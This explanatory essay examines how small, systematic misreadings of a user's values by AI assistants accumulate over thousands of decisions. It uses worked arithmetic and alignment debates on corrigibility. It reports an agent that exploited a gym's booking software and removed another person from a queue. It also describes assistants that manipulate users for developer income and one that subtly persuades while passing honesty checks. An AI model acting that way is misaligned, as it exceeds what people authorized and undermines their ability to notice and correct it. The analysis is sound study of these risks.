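# How small misreadings of a person's values add up when an AI assistant makes thousands of decisions

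## What it means for an assistant to misread someone's values many times over

An AI assistant, or AI agent, is a system that makes or carries out decisions on behalf of a person or an organization, called its principal. These decisions include booking a flight, answering an email and picking one brand of rice over another. Each depends on what the principal cares about and how much, which the assistant cannot look up. It has to estimate this from instructions, past choices and whatever other data it can reach. The estimate is usually called value inference, and it will nearly always be a little off.

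A small misreading of someone's values hardly matters in a single decision. If an assistant picks a slightly more expensive restaurant than the person would have picked, they forget about it after dinner. The effect of several thousand such dinners, replies and purchases is less obvious. The mistakes may cancel out. They may also leave the principal with a household budget or a circle of friends that they never chose and can't trace to any single decision. Drift is a change that builds up over many decisions in a direction the principal did not choose. Organizations could drift too, and so could a culture in which millions of people rely on the same model.

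### How an assistant estimates what someone wants

Requests leave most things out. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, a paper on how the company's Gemini model uses personal data, gives the example of a request for restaurants near the user's hotel on an upcoming trip. The request doesn't specify the hotel, date, cuisine or price. Gemini searches the user's email for the hotel reservation and flight arrival time, then looks at past restaurant reservations and saved places. The email search can establish where the user is staying and when they arrive, but Gemini can only guess what they would like to eat next from where they have eaten before.

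With memory, an assistant can make a wider range of such guesses. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announces a personal agent for the general public that makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person has mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or take account of friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* adds that such agents also use schedules and previous instructions. An agent designed this way could still be basing purchases in November on a passing remark from March.

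Once the agent has a goal, it works in a cycle. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases, in which the agent plans a step, acts through an external tool, then observes the result and confirms or revises the plan. Each pass contains choices, and the user sees few of them. Katherine Bindley notes in a Wall Street Journal report, also published by Mint, that agents often do not explain their steps to the user and typically ask permission only for major things such as purchases or deleting files. Choices such as which hotels to compare, how warmly to word a message, or which of two clashing appointments to move are the least likely to come up for approval.

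Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and conclude that the user loves golf, when the user actually loves a son who plays it. Google suggests that the user correct Gemini. The trade publication MediaPost reports a related problem that Google calls "tunnel vision", in which the model relies too heavily on one personal inference where it does not apply, for example when a user who loves coffee shops asks for a plan for a trip to Australia.

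Both mistakes have causes that persist. The golf photos stay in the album, so unless somebody intervenes, the same evidence will support the same wrong guess the next time the user asks for a weekend plan or a birthday present.

### What people hand over

Several large companies released personal agents in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September, and The Week's *Muse* counted 11 million downloads in the US and Canada by the time it reached Britain. Muse can send emails, manage a calendar, buy groceries, negotiate over home insurance and wait on hold. The Romanian news site HotNews describes three rivals. Google's Gemini Spark goes through email and organizes a schedule in the background, and OpenAI's Dots carry a project from start to finish while the user does something else. Anthropic presented the third, a work assistant called Claude Duet, on 21 October.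 According to Business Today's *Claude Duet vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT Work vs Meta Muse*, Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, drafts next steps, and carries over what Claude already remembers about the user.

Product descriptions show what an agent can do, which may differ a good deal from what people ask it to do. Yang and colleagues studied requests made between 9 July and 22 October 2025 to Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. They classified every agentic query from a random sample of 100,000 agent users, counting a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email or a calendar.

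Work on documents, accounts, email and the like made up 36% of the queries, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common task was help with course exercises (9.4%), followed by summarizing research (6.7%), creating or editing documents (6.6%) and searching for products (6.4%). Personal use accounted for 55% of queries, professional use for 30% and educational use for 16%.

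Much of this has little to do with anyone's values. A statistics exercise has the same right answer whoever asks. Product search is different, because an agent that narrows several hundred kettles to four has already applied some view of what the buyer cares about, even if the buyer makes the final choice. Making a purchase is not among the ten most common tasks. Yang and colleagues note that the sample leans towards early adopters. It also leaves out enterprise accounts, and five of the six authors work for Perplexity. The study counts queries and does not record how many separate choices the agent made within each one.

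Evidence from late 2026 suggests that most people delegate very little to AI agents. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports company figures showing that people booked 320 million Uber rides in the week of Halloween, while AI agents booked four rides. DoorDash, which delivers billions of orders a year, reported several hundred from agents. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reported a poll of 1,442 Australian adults by the research firm Conjointly, in which half would not let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking first. The most acceptable task was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow.

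These figures leave out the email, scheduling and research that agents do without placing an order, so they probably understate how many decisions agents make. Still, assistants that make thousands of decisions a year for one ordinary person mostly don't exist yet. The reason to think about them now is that products are heading in that direction.

### Failures that are not drift

Most of the agent mishaps that reach the newspapers are single, conspicuous errors, whereas drift comes from repeated errors that nobody would bother to report. The Indian Express describes an Australian man who asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed a person who was ahead of him in the queue. It seriously misjudged what the man had authorized, but this was one event, and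 it was conspicuous enough for him to find out and tell others.

Other mishaps involve no misreading of values. In the Mint report, a mother in Austin had Muse organize her son's thirteenth birthday party. The agent merged two invited children who shared a first name and listed one child as coming. It understood that she wanted a correct guest list but failed to produce one. A more competent agent with the same understanding would have got it right. Competence alone does not help when an agent has misread a value. If it wrongly believes its user is a golfer, for example, greater competence may only make it better at finding tee times.

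Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) summarizes a 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel and co-authors, which lists assistants "misaligned with user interests" separately from assistants that manipulate users for the benefit of developers or third parties. The Week reports that Meta's long-term plan is to take a small fee on purchases made through Muse. An assistant tuned to raise that income by steering people towards buying would be manipulating them, while one that honestly overestimates how much its user enjoys new things would be misreading them. The two may be hard to distinguish from outside, because a year of receipts might look much the same in either case.

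### Trying to do what someone wants, and being wrong about it

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as an AI trying to do what its user wants it to do. An honest assistant can meet this definition and still be mistaken about what the user wants. For example, an assistant that books a round of golf for the devoted father because it mistakenly assumes golf is his passion is intent-aligned. Value alignment is more demanding because it requires the system itself to hold the right values and act on them.

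The difference matters because defenders of intent alignment tolerate mistakes about values. They reason that an assistant which is really trying to help will be correctable, meaning that it accepts correction and does not resist being changed, so the principal can fix a mistake when it shows up. If the father says he does not like golf, the assistant stops booking it. Current products partly support this kind of correction. Meta gives Muse's users a full record of what the agent has done and lets them tell it to forget specific things it has learned. But the father has to see the golf booking before he can object to it. Slow drift is a problem for this defence because the assistant may be intent-aligned and correctable throughout, while no single mistake is big enough to prompt a correction.

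### Random error, systematic error and the threshold of notice

Suppose each decision has an outcome the person would have wanted if they had given it their full attention. The error is the gap between that outcome and what the assistant chose, and it has two parts.

Random error varies from decision to decision and averages to zero. The assistant books a table somewhat too expensive on Tuesday and somewhat too cheap on Friday. Systematic error leans the same way across decisions: whatever else is going on, the tables are on average a little too expensive. Written out for decision number *i*,

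*eᵢ = b + rᵢ*

where *eᵢ* is the error, *b* is the systematic part and *rᵢ* is the random part. Anyone looking at a single decision sees only *eᵢ*. They cannot tell how much of it comes from *b*.

A shared error is a systematic error that one model makes for many principals at once. If a widely used model slightly favored expensive restaurants, for example, it would push a great many diners toward them.

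The threshold of notice is the smallest deviation from what the principal wants that the principal would detect or object to. The principal may not see a deviation, or may see it and let it go because, for example, complaining about a slightly stiff email takes more effort than the email is worth. Either way, the assistant receives no correction.

### Four conditions

The claim that small misreadings can add up to a changed life, organization or culture holds only if four things are true together.

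1. The errors lean the same way. If they are purely random, they have no common direction in which to carry the principal.
2. Each error passes unnoticed, in the sense that it stays below the principal's threshold of notice.
3. The total is large enough to matter. A bias can be perfectly consistent and still come to nothing that anyone would mind.
4. Nobody corrects the total. A person can miss every single error and still catch the sum, for instance from a bank statement at the end of the year.

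The last condition depends on the person's baseline, which is what they compare the present with. A fixed baseline stays at some earlier state, such as what they spent before they had the assistant. A moving baseline follows recent experience, so they always compare the present with something like last month, which already includes most of the drift.

The claim requires all four to hold for the same assistant and the same principal over the same period, and no study so far seems to have tested that combination.

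### An invented principal with 10,000 decisions a year

In a hypothetical case, an assistant makes 10,000 decisions a year for a woman, about 27 a day. Many of them trade money against time, such as choosing between delivery and a trip to the shop, a direct flight and one with a change, or a taxi and the bus. The error in each of these decisions is the amount the assistant spends minus the amount she would have wanted to spend, in dollars.

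The random part of the error has a standard deviation of $5, which means that about two thirds of the random errors fall within $5 of zero if they follow the usual bell curve. The systematic part is an average overspend of $0.50 per decision. It arises because the assistant values her time slightly more than she does, perhaps because it learned her habits during an unusually busy month. She notices only errors larger than $20, so she complains about a taxi that costs $24 more than she would have paid but says nothing about one that costs $6 more.

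| Quantity | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 10,000 |
| Random error (standard deviation) | $5 per decision |
| Systematic error | $0.50 per decision |
| Threshold of notice | $20 |

The figures are hypothetical and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Judging by the booking data, nobody currently delegates anywhere near twenty-seven decisions a day, but the number is more plausible than it sounds because one request can contain many decisions. The birthday party in Austin was a single job that involved wording a text to each parent, choosing nearby restaurants and arranging goody bags. The assistant in the example is intent-aligned, and it would change its behaviour at once if the woman told it that she minds spending money more than it supposes. But on any one receipt, the fifty cents is a tenth of the ordinary variation and a fortieth of what it would take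 to make her complain.

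## Mathematical models of when small errors cancel, add up or compound

### Adding up a year of decisions

Over *N* decisions, the errors *eᵢ = b + rᵢ* come to

*(b + r₁) + (b + r₂) + … = Nb + (r₁ + r₂ + …)*

The systematic part adds the same amount, *b*, to every decision, so its total over *N* decisions is *Nb*. The random parts partly offset one another. If they are independent, their variances add, so their sum has variance *Ns²*, where *s* is the standard deviation of each one. The standard deviation of the sum is therefore *s√N*, so the random total typically grows more slowly than the systematic total as the number of decisions increases.

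For the invented woman whose assistant makes 10,000 decisions a year, the systematic part comes to 10,000 × $0.50, or $5,000, and the random part to about $5 × 100, or $500 in either direction.

| Decisions | Systematic total | Typical random total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $158 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

She notices hardly any of this. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on $0.50, the assistant overspends by more than $20 about 0.48 times a year and underspends by more than $20 about 0.21 times, for a total of roughly 0.7 noticeable deviations a year. With no bias, the total would be 0.63. The bias that costs her $5,000 a year therefore gives her one extra reason to complain roughly every eighteen years. Real errors probably have fatter tails than a bell curve, since agents sometimes do something outlandish, and then she would complain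 more often. But outlandish errors can go in either direction, so complaints about them would be little evidence of the $0.50 bias.

Whether the total matters depends on *b* as much as on *N*. A bias of one cent per decision comes to $100 a year, which few people would mind. But a threshold on single decisions limits the total only very loosely. Ten thousand errors of just under $20 would cost her nearly $200,000, even though she wouldn't object to any single receipt.

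Random errors cancel much less well if they are even slightly correlated. If any two of them have a correlation of just 0.01, the typical random total for the year rises from $500 to about $5,000. A correlation of that size would arise if all the year's errors shared a hidden component with a standard deviation of $0.50, perhaps because the assistant learned her preferences during one particular month. For that year, the hidden component acts like a systematic error, except that nobody can predict its direction. If millions of assistants each learned from a different person's unusual month, individuals' spending would drift up or down but average spending would hardly change, because only an error shared across assistants would move everyone's spending in the same direction.

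### Where a common direction comes from

One source is what an assistant falls back on when it knows little about someone, which is usually what most people want. A sensible estimate mixes the two kinds of evidence:

*estimate = w × (the person's own data) + (1 − w) × (the average person)*

Suppose the woman values an hour of her time at $20, the average user values an hour at $30, and the assistant gives her own data 90% of the weight. It will estimate her value at $21. That error has the same sign in every decision that trades money against time, and it shrinks only as the assistant gives her own data more weight. For someone who values an hour at $40, the estimate would be $39. The errors would be largest for the users furthest from the average, but they average to zero across all users, so a company that checked only its average error would find nothing wrong.

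Popularity can have a similar effect. A well-known restaurant has thousands of reviews and an obscure one has six, so an assistant that wants evidence before it recommends anything will keep recommending the well-known one. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly current agents narrow people's choices in this way.

Choosing among noisy estimates can also produce a lean, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option is often one whose error happened to be positive, so it tends to be worth less than estimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's basic example, in which all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors. On average,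 the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options and by 1.54 when there are ten.

This follows from comparing the chosen option with the truly best one. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's. Its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's overestimate. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

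Disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after learning of an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

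An assistant that is equally unsure about every restaurant will overrate whichever one it picks, which causes disappointment but not drift, because it won't favor any particular kind. Drift appears when the assistant is less sure about some options than about others. Suppose it knows exactly how good one familiar restaurant is and compares it with four unfamiliar ones, each worse by half a standard deviation of the assistant's estimation error. Each unfamiliar restaurant has a 31% chance of looking better than the familiar one, and the chance that at least one of them does is 77%. If the assistant made fresh estimates every evening, it would send the woman to one of the worse, unfamiliar restaurants about three evenings in four.

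A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels include large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins.

The post's remedy, from Smith and Winkler, is to treat each estimate as uncertain and pull it towards the value expected beforehand, pulling harder on noisier estimates. In the coin example, that should bring the 60 below 50. But this is the same pull towards the average that led the assistant to put the woman's time at $21. An assistant that discounts its uncertain estimates too little will choose too many options it understands badly, and one that discounts them too much will choose too many familiar or popular ones. To get the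 discount right, it needs to know how wrong its estimates tend to be and what to expect before it has any evidence. Commenters on the post doubted that people usually know the second.

### Errors that change later decisions

The sums so far are for decisions that don't affect each other. That is reasonable for taxis, since taking one today does not change tomorrow's fare. But if the assistant declines a friend's invitation on the woman's behalf, the friend may not send another, and next month the assistant would be managing a slightly emptier calendar than she would otherwise have had.

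In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behavior. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations the expert would have met, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T²ε*.

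The bound grows with *T²* because one mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never got into. The training data don't cover that situation, so a mistake at step *t* can lead to mistakes at all *T − t* remaining steps. Adding up *ε(T − t)* over all the steps gives about *εT²/2*, which also grows with *T²*.

Mistakes do compound this badly in some learning problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites the case of a system that predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next prediction. It also cites a formula for the expected number of mistakes. For a sequence of 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not carry over.

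These are worst cases, and the bound is uninformative for long sequences. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 10,000 decisions, the bound is 100,000 mistakes, ten times the number of decisions. Most household decisions also depend on each other far less than the steps in driving a car or predicting a sequence do.

Ross and colleagues found a way to slow the growth by keeping the expert involved. In their algorithm, DAgger, the learner acts, and the expert then says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the cycle. The extra cost is then roughly *uTε*, which grows in proportion to *T* as long as *u* stays constant. Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over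 immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small, but if a mistake has lasting consequences, *u* can grow with *T*, and the guarantee is then no better than before. The result also requires the learner to be capable of imitating the expert well across all the situations it reaches.

If DAgger is applied to a personal assistant, the woman is the expert, and she would have to give an answer for every situation the assistant reaches, including those in which nothing looks wrong. If she speaks up only when an error exceeds $20, she supplies almost none of those answers. Even if she supplied all of them, her corrections could stop errors from compounding, but the errors would still add up linearly, which is how fifty cents became $5,000.

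### An assistant that learns from its own choices

An assistant can also distort the evidence it learns from. Suppose a person goes to a new restaurant on 30% of their evenings out. Each month the assistant calculates that share from recent history and uses it to guide bookings, but the share it books is always one percentage point lower, perhaps because it settles close calls in favor of places it knows the person likes.

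Whether the error accumulates depends on whose choices are in the history. If the assistant learns only from choices the person makes unaided, the history stays at 30% and the assistant books 29% every month. If it learns from its own bookings, it books 29% in the first month, takes that as the person's taste, books 28% in the second, and reaches 18% by the twelfth.

With ten evenings out a month, one percentage point is one dinner every ten months, which nobody would notice. Over the year, the person misses about one new restaurant if the assistant learns from their own choices, and about eight if it learns from its own bookings. In the second case, the shortfall is one point in the first month, two in the second and so on, so the total after *n* months is *n(n + 1)/2* points. This grows roughly quadratically, like the worst case in imitation learning, although here the assistant makes an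 error of the same size each month.

The result does not depend much on the exact form of the error. If the assistant lost a thirtieth of the current share each month instead of a full point, it would reach 20% after a year. The proportion of the person's own unaided choices in the data matters much more. If that fraction is *f*, the share eventually settles at 30 − 1/*f* percent, which is 28% if half the choices are unaided and 20% if only a tenth are. With fewer unaided choices, the decline also takes longer to stop.

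All this assumes that the person's taste doesn't change. After a year of familiar restaurants, they may have come to prefer them, in which case the baseline has moved and the choices they make without the assistant will reflect the drift too.

Real products could have this problem. Once an agent makes most of the restaurant reservations that Gemini draws on, the record will mostly show the agent's choices, unless the software tracks who made each choice.

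### Small losses for each person and large shifts overall

The woman loses less than the $5,000 because she gets something for the money. If the assistant values her hour at $21 and she values it at $20, it wrongly buys time-saving purchases that cost between $20 and $21 per hour saved. On average she pays about $20.50 for an hour that is worth $20 to her. If all $5,000 went on purchases like these, she would be only about $120 worse off by her own valuation, though her budget would have shifted by the full $5,000.

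The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen examined this asymmetry in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985). Near a person's best choice, satisfaction changes very little, much as the ground is nearly level near the top of a hill. A small deviation *d* therefore reduces satisfaction by an amount proportional to *d²*, which economists call a second-order loss, so halving the deviation cuts the loss to a quarter. But the person's purchases change by *d* itself, a first-order amount. Akerlof and Yellen showed that when some people are nearly rational in this way, the whole economy can shift by a first-order amount even though those people lose very little.

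Suppose a million people each eat out ten times a month, and their assistants share an error that moves 2% of their dinners from independent restaurants to chains. Assume that getting every dinner wrong would cost a person the equivalent of $100 a month, and that the loss grows with the square of the share of dinners that are wrong. The error then costs each person four cents a month and moves 200,000 dinners. Halving the error would reduce the cost per person to a penny but still move 100,000 dinners.

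A four-cent loss is too small for anyone to look into, but some independent restaurants might still close. This seems to me the most plausible way for small misreadings to change a culture, because no single person has to be noticeably worse off. However, the error has to be shared across people, and it matters only if they care about something their own dinner choices barely affect, such as whether independent restaurants survive.

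Being near the best choice keeps a person's losses small only while the total deviation stays small. If 10,000 small deviations affect 10,000 unrelated things, the losses add. If they all draw on one savings account, the loss depends on the square of the total deviation, which for equal deviations is 10,000 times the sum of the separate squares. The estimate of $120 therefore holds only if spending an extra $5,000 leaves the woman's finances roughly where they were. It could be far too low for someone saving for a deposit on a flat.

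### Values about patterns

Some things people value, such as eating a varied diet or keeping in touch with a brother, depend on many decisions taken together. An assistant can make decisions that are each right on their own and still leave the person, over a year, with a monotonous diet or little contact with their brother.

Take again the person who goes somewhere new on 30% of evenings, and suppose the assistant can't predict which evenings those will be. If its developers train it to match the person's choice between new and familiar as often as possible, its best policy is to book a familiar place every time, which matches on 70% of evenings. An assistant that booked somewhere new on a random 30% of evenings would match on only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

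Random errors may do some good by adding variety, as when an assistant occasionally books the wrong restaurant. But they do not cancel where people value consistency. If a manager wants to treat staff equally, an assistant that is too harsh to one employee does not make up for it by being too kind to another, because it has treated both wrongly even though its average tone is right.

The formula *eᵢ = b + rᵢ* can still describe such cases if *i* stands for a month or a year and the error is the gap between the pattern the person got and the pattern they wanted. This gap is hard to notice because people see receipts and bookings one at a time, and the pattern is visible only when someone puts them together.

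### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Psychologists have long argued about whether an effect that is tiny in a single event can matter over many. Robert Abelson argued that it can in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), using baseball as his example. He calculated that differences in batting skill account for only about a third of one percent of the variation in whether a major-league player gets a hit in a single at-bat. Skill still matters because a player bats hundreds of times in a season.

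Comparing *Nb* with *s√N* shows roughly how many repetitions it takes for a bias to exceed the noise. Abelson assumed that players average 0.270 hits per turn at bat, with a standard deviation in skill of 0.025. A player one standard deviation above average can expect 12.5 extra hits in 500 turns, while luck alone typically shifts the total by about ten, so even after a long season the effect of skill is only slightly larger than that of luck. The bias in the running example exceeds the noise after 100 decisions because it is larger relative to that noise.

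Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich applied the idea to organizations in *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* (1996). They simulated a company with eight levels, from 500 jobs at the bottom to ten at the top, and started with equal numbers of men and women. The company promoted the people with the highest evaluation scores, after adding a small bonus to men's scores. When sex accounted for 1% of the variation in scores, women ended up with 35% of the top jobs. When it accounted for 5%, they held 29%.

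The bias builds up because each round of promotion draws on the people who got through the previous one. An AI assistant that drafted a company's evaluations could have the same effect. But the simulation assumes that the same bias applies at every level and that nobody notices the result and corrects it, so it isn't evidence that real companies work like this.

Farid Anvari and colleagues object to assuming that small effects accumulate by default. In *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* (2023), they argue that researchers who claim a small effect matters should give reasons others can check and consider mechanisms that might counteract the effect as well as those that might amplify it.

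The total error can level off if something counteracts it. The woman's assistant overspends by about $417 a month. Suppose she sees that her balance is low and economizes elsewhere, making up a quarter of the outstanding overspend each month. The overspend then never gets above about $1,700, however long she keeps the assistant and even if she doesn't know why her balance is low. Nothing offsets a good batter's extra hits, so they keep adding up. Whether small misreadings accumulate therefore depends partly on the area of life, since people economize when their bank balance is low but may do nothing when a friend stops sending invitations.

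### Comparison with the person's own mistakes

All these calculations compare the assistant's choices with choices made with full attention, but nobody gives full attention to 10,000 decisions a year. Without the assistant, the woman might take taxis whenever she was tired and overspend by an average of eighty cents per decision. That would cost her $8,000 a year, so even the biased assistant would save her $3,000.

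In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to delegate to an agent whose values differ from one's own. They weigh the agent's alignment against its reach (the options and problems it has access to) and the accuracy of its beliefs. People make the same tradeoff when they pay a financial adviser whose fees they would rather avoid.

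Better information does not always make up for misalignment. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before deciding whether to open the box for her, but he overvalues every payoff by 4 or undervalues every payoff by 3, with equal probability. Averaged over the twelve cases the paper lists, Bob's decisions would earn Alice about 1.92, so she does slightly better without him.

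Delegating can still be worthwhile when the assistant has access to better options. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, and Bob can open the same three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, but the average payoff per box is 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. Bob could charge her 1 per box and she would still gain by delegating. The woman's fifty cents works like such a fee. If the assistant finds prices that are on average a dollar better than those she would have found, she should keep it despite the bias.

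Delegating every possible decision is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to do so only if she would agree with the agent's preferences between any two options after learning what it believes and wants. In practice, this requires near-perfect alignment. An ordinary user does not need an assistant that meets this standard, because she faces a limited range of decisions and may care only about how they turn out on average. However, the framework does not yet cover sequences of decisions, including those where an assistant's errors alter later choices. A principal also has to know she is paying a fifty-cent fee before she can take it into account.

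Some misalignment can even help. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that narrows a list of options for a person who then makes the final choice but sometimes misjudges what they prefer. In one example, Alice chooses among three driving routes. On her own, she picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. If a map application shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. The application has ranked the worst route above the second best, contrary to Alice's own preferences, but in doing so it has removed the route she might have mistaken for the best.

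This works only under certain conditions. Song and colleagues prove that swapping two of the person's least valued options in the algorithm's ranking helps the person, while moving their favorite down and a worse option up always harms them. Under one of their standard models of noisy choice, misalignment also tends to do harm when the person is very error-prone or when the swapped options are both near the top of their list. The most important condition is that the person makes the final choice. If the application picks the route itself, Alice cannot make the mistake that its odd ranking would have prevented.

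Song and colleagues also consider one algorithm that serves many people. If 99% of users have one set of preferences and 1% have completely different ones, the algorithm that produces the most total benefit follows the majority, and the minority can end up worse off than if they had chosen alone. In some cases, a little randomness in what the algorithm shows leaves everyone better off than if they had chosen alone. Most users can usually recognize that an occasional unusual option is not for them, so it does them little harm, and it gives the minority a chance to pick something they want.

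## Arguments about whether a person who can correct the assistant will stop the drift

In the invented example, the woman's assistant overspends by $5,000 a year but would stop at once if she told it to. People who work on AI alignment disagree about how much that protects her. Paul Christiano argues that an assistant that welcomes correction needs only a rough idea of what its user wants, because it will help repair its own errors. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated the point with him online, answers that small errors can also change the user, who may then see nothing to correct.

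### The case for correctability

Christiano set out the argument in *Corrigibility*, a 2017 post that uses the word to mean correctability in a broad sense. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right one, fix its mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in control. He argues that such a system doesn't have to share his values exactly. Even if it knows his preferences only approximately, it knows he would want the approximation to get better, so it will help him improve it. He concludes that any starting point that is close enough leads towards an acceptable result. He calls the set of these starting points a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes.

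Christiano contrasts this with an assistant that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term values it supposedly shares with its user. If those values differ even slightly, the assistant and the user become adversaries. The assistant he has in mind switches off when the user presses the button simply because the user prefers that. It doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that someone who presses "off" wants it to stop, or that people don't want it to lie to them. The woman's assistant could overestimate the value of her time by 5% and still predict both correctly.

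A year later, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano gave the example of an intent-aligned assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Knowing more about the person would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Christiano also considered slow drift. He wrote that as people combine AI systems into more powerful ones, the values of the combined system may shift. He argued that the system will keep trying to correct the shift unless it is large enough to destroy the system's correctability.

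The strongest version of the argument relies on the assistant to find its own mistakes, so the user doesn't have to notice them. An assistant trying to understand its user better has a reason to look for them. After a month, it might tell the woman that she is spending about $400 more than her old bank statements suggest, and ask whether she minds. If assistants reliably did this, the drift in her budget would end in the first month.

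Christiano is mainly concerned about powerful future systems that could take control away from people. He would probably regard a skewed household budget as an ordinary mistake, so it isn't a counterexample to his view. It is unclear whether his argument, which was designed for disasters, also applies to errors this minor.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique on the same network of forums, argues that nothing in the original version of corrigibility pulls a system towards becoming more correctable. Everything else about the system improves, because its engineers get the chance to try again. On this account, the benefit is less automatic, because someone has to look at the results and find the fault. In the woman's household, she has to do this.

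### When a helpful assistant would ask

According to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an aligned assistant decides whether to ask if a person prefers apples or oranges by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. Christiano adds that the assistant may misjudge this and fail to ask when it should.

The woman's case shows how that could happen. By her own valuation, the misjudgment of her time costs her about $120 a year, or 1.2 cents per decision. A question that takes ten seconds to answer costs her about 5.6 cents at $20 an hour. An assistant that considers each decision separately will therefore never ask, and it will be right not to each time. But the answer to one general question, such as how much she would pay to save an hour, would improve all 10,000 decisions. Even a five-minute answer would cost her $1.67 and could save her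 most of the $120.

Whether a well-meaning assistant catches its own drift may therefore depend on whether it judges the value of asking a question by one decision or by a whole year of decisions. It also has to suspect that it might be wrong. In Google's golf example, hundreds of photos support the same false conclusion, so the assistant would have little reason to ask about it.

Dai doubted that developers can teach this kind of judgment safely. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he considered a training method that shows an AI's human supervisor information only in small pieces, so that nothing in it can mislead or manipulate the supervisor. He argued that this produces an overly literal supervisor with no independent sense of what the user wants or needs. A sufficiently powerful system might later learn these things from outside sources, but Dai was not convinced that it could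 do this safely either.

### Wei Dai's objections and Christiano's replies

Dai put several of his objections to Christiano in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), a post by another alignment researcher, Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing employer, a billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures to put on top.

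In Armstrong's example, a valet helps a billionaire make a decision. A good valet would pick a representative selection of options or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on. But if the billionaire wants to give the money to charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, the valet could emphasize administrative costs, animals or health, and each would fit what the billionaire already half believes. Armstrong concludes that the more powerful and long-term an AI's decisions are, the less correctable it can be without first working out what people value.

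Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that most of these behaviors are acceptable if the assistant has no ulterior motive. Ideally, it would describe the ways it could persuade the billionaire and ask which he would endorse.

Christiano proposed that a user test the assistant by asking what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers that it is trying to make the user believe something, the user can object, and a correctable assistant will stop. If it lies, further questions are likely to expose inconsistencies unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure.

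Dai responded by describing an assistant that passes this test. It openly offers to discuss whether the user should hold a certain value and presents the arguments on both sides as clearly as it can. But it gives some kinds of argument slightly too much weight, and its clear presentation makes them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as they like, get honest answers and still end up persuaded of something wrong. Christiano's test detects bad motives, and this assistant has none. The woman could question her assistant all afternoon, and it would truthfully tell her only that it is trying to save her time where the time is worth the money.

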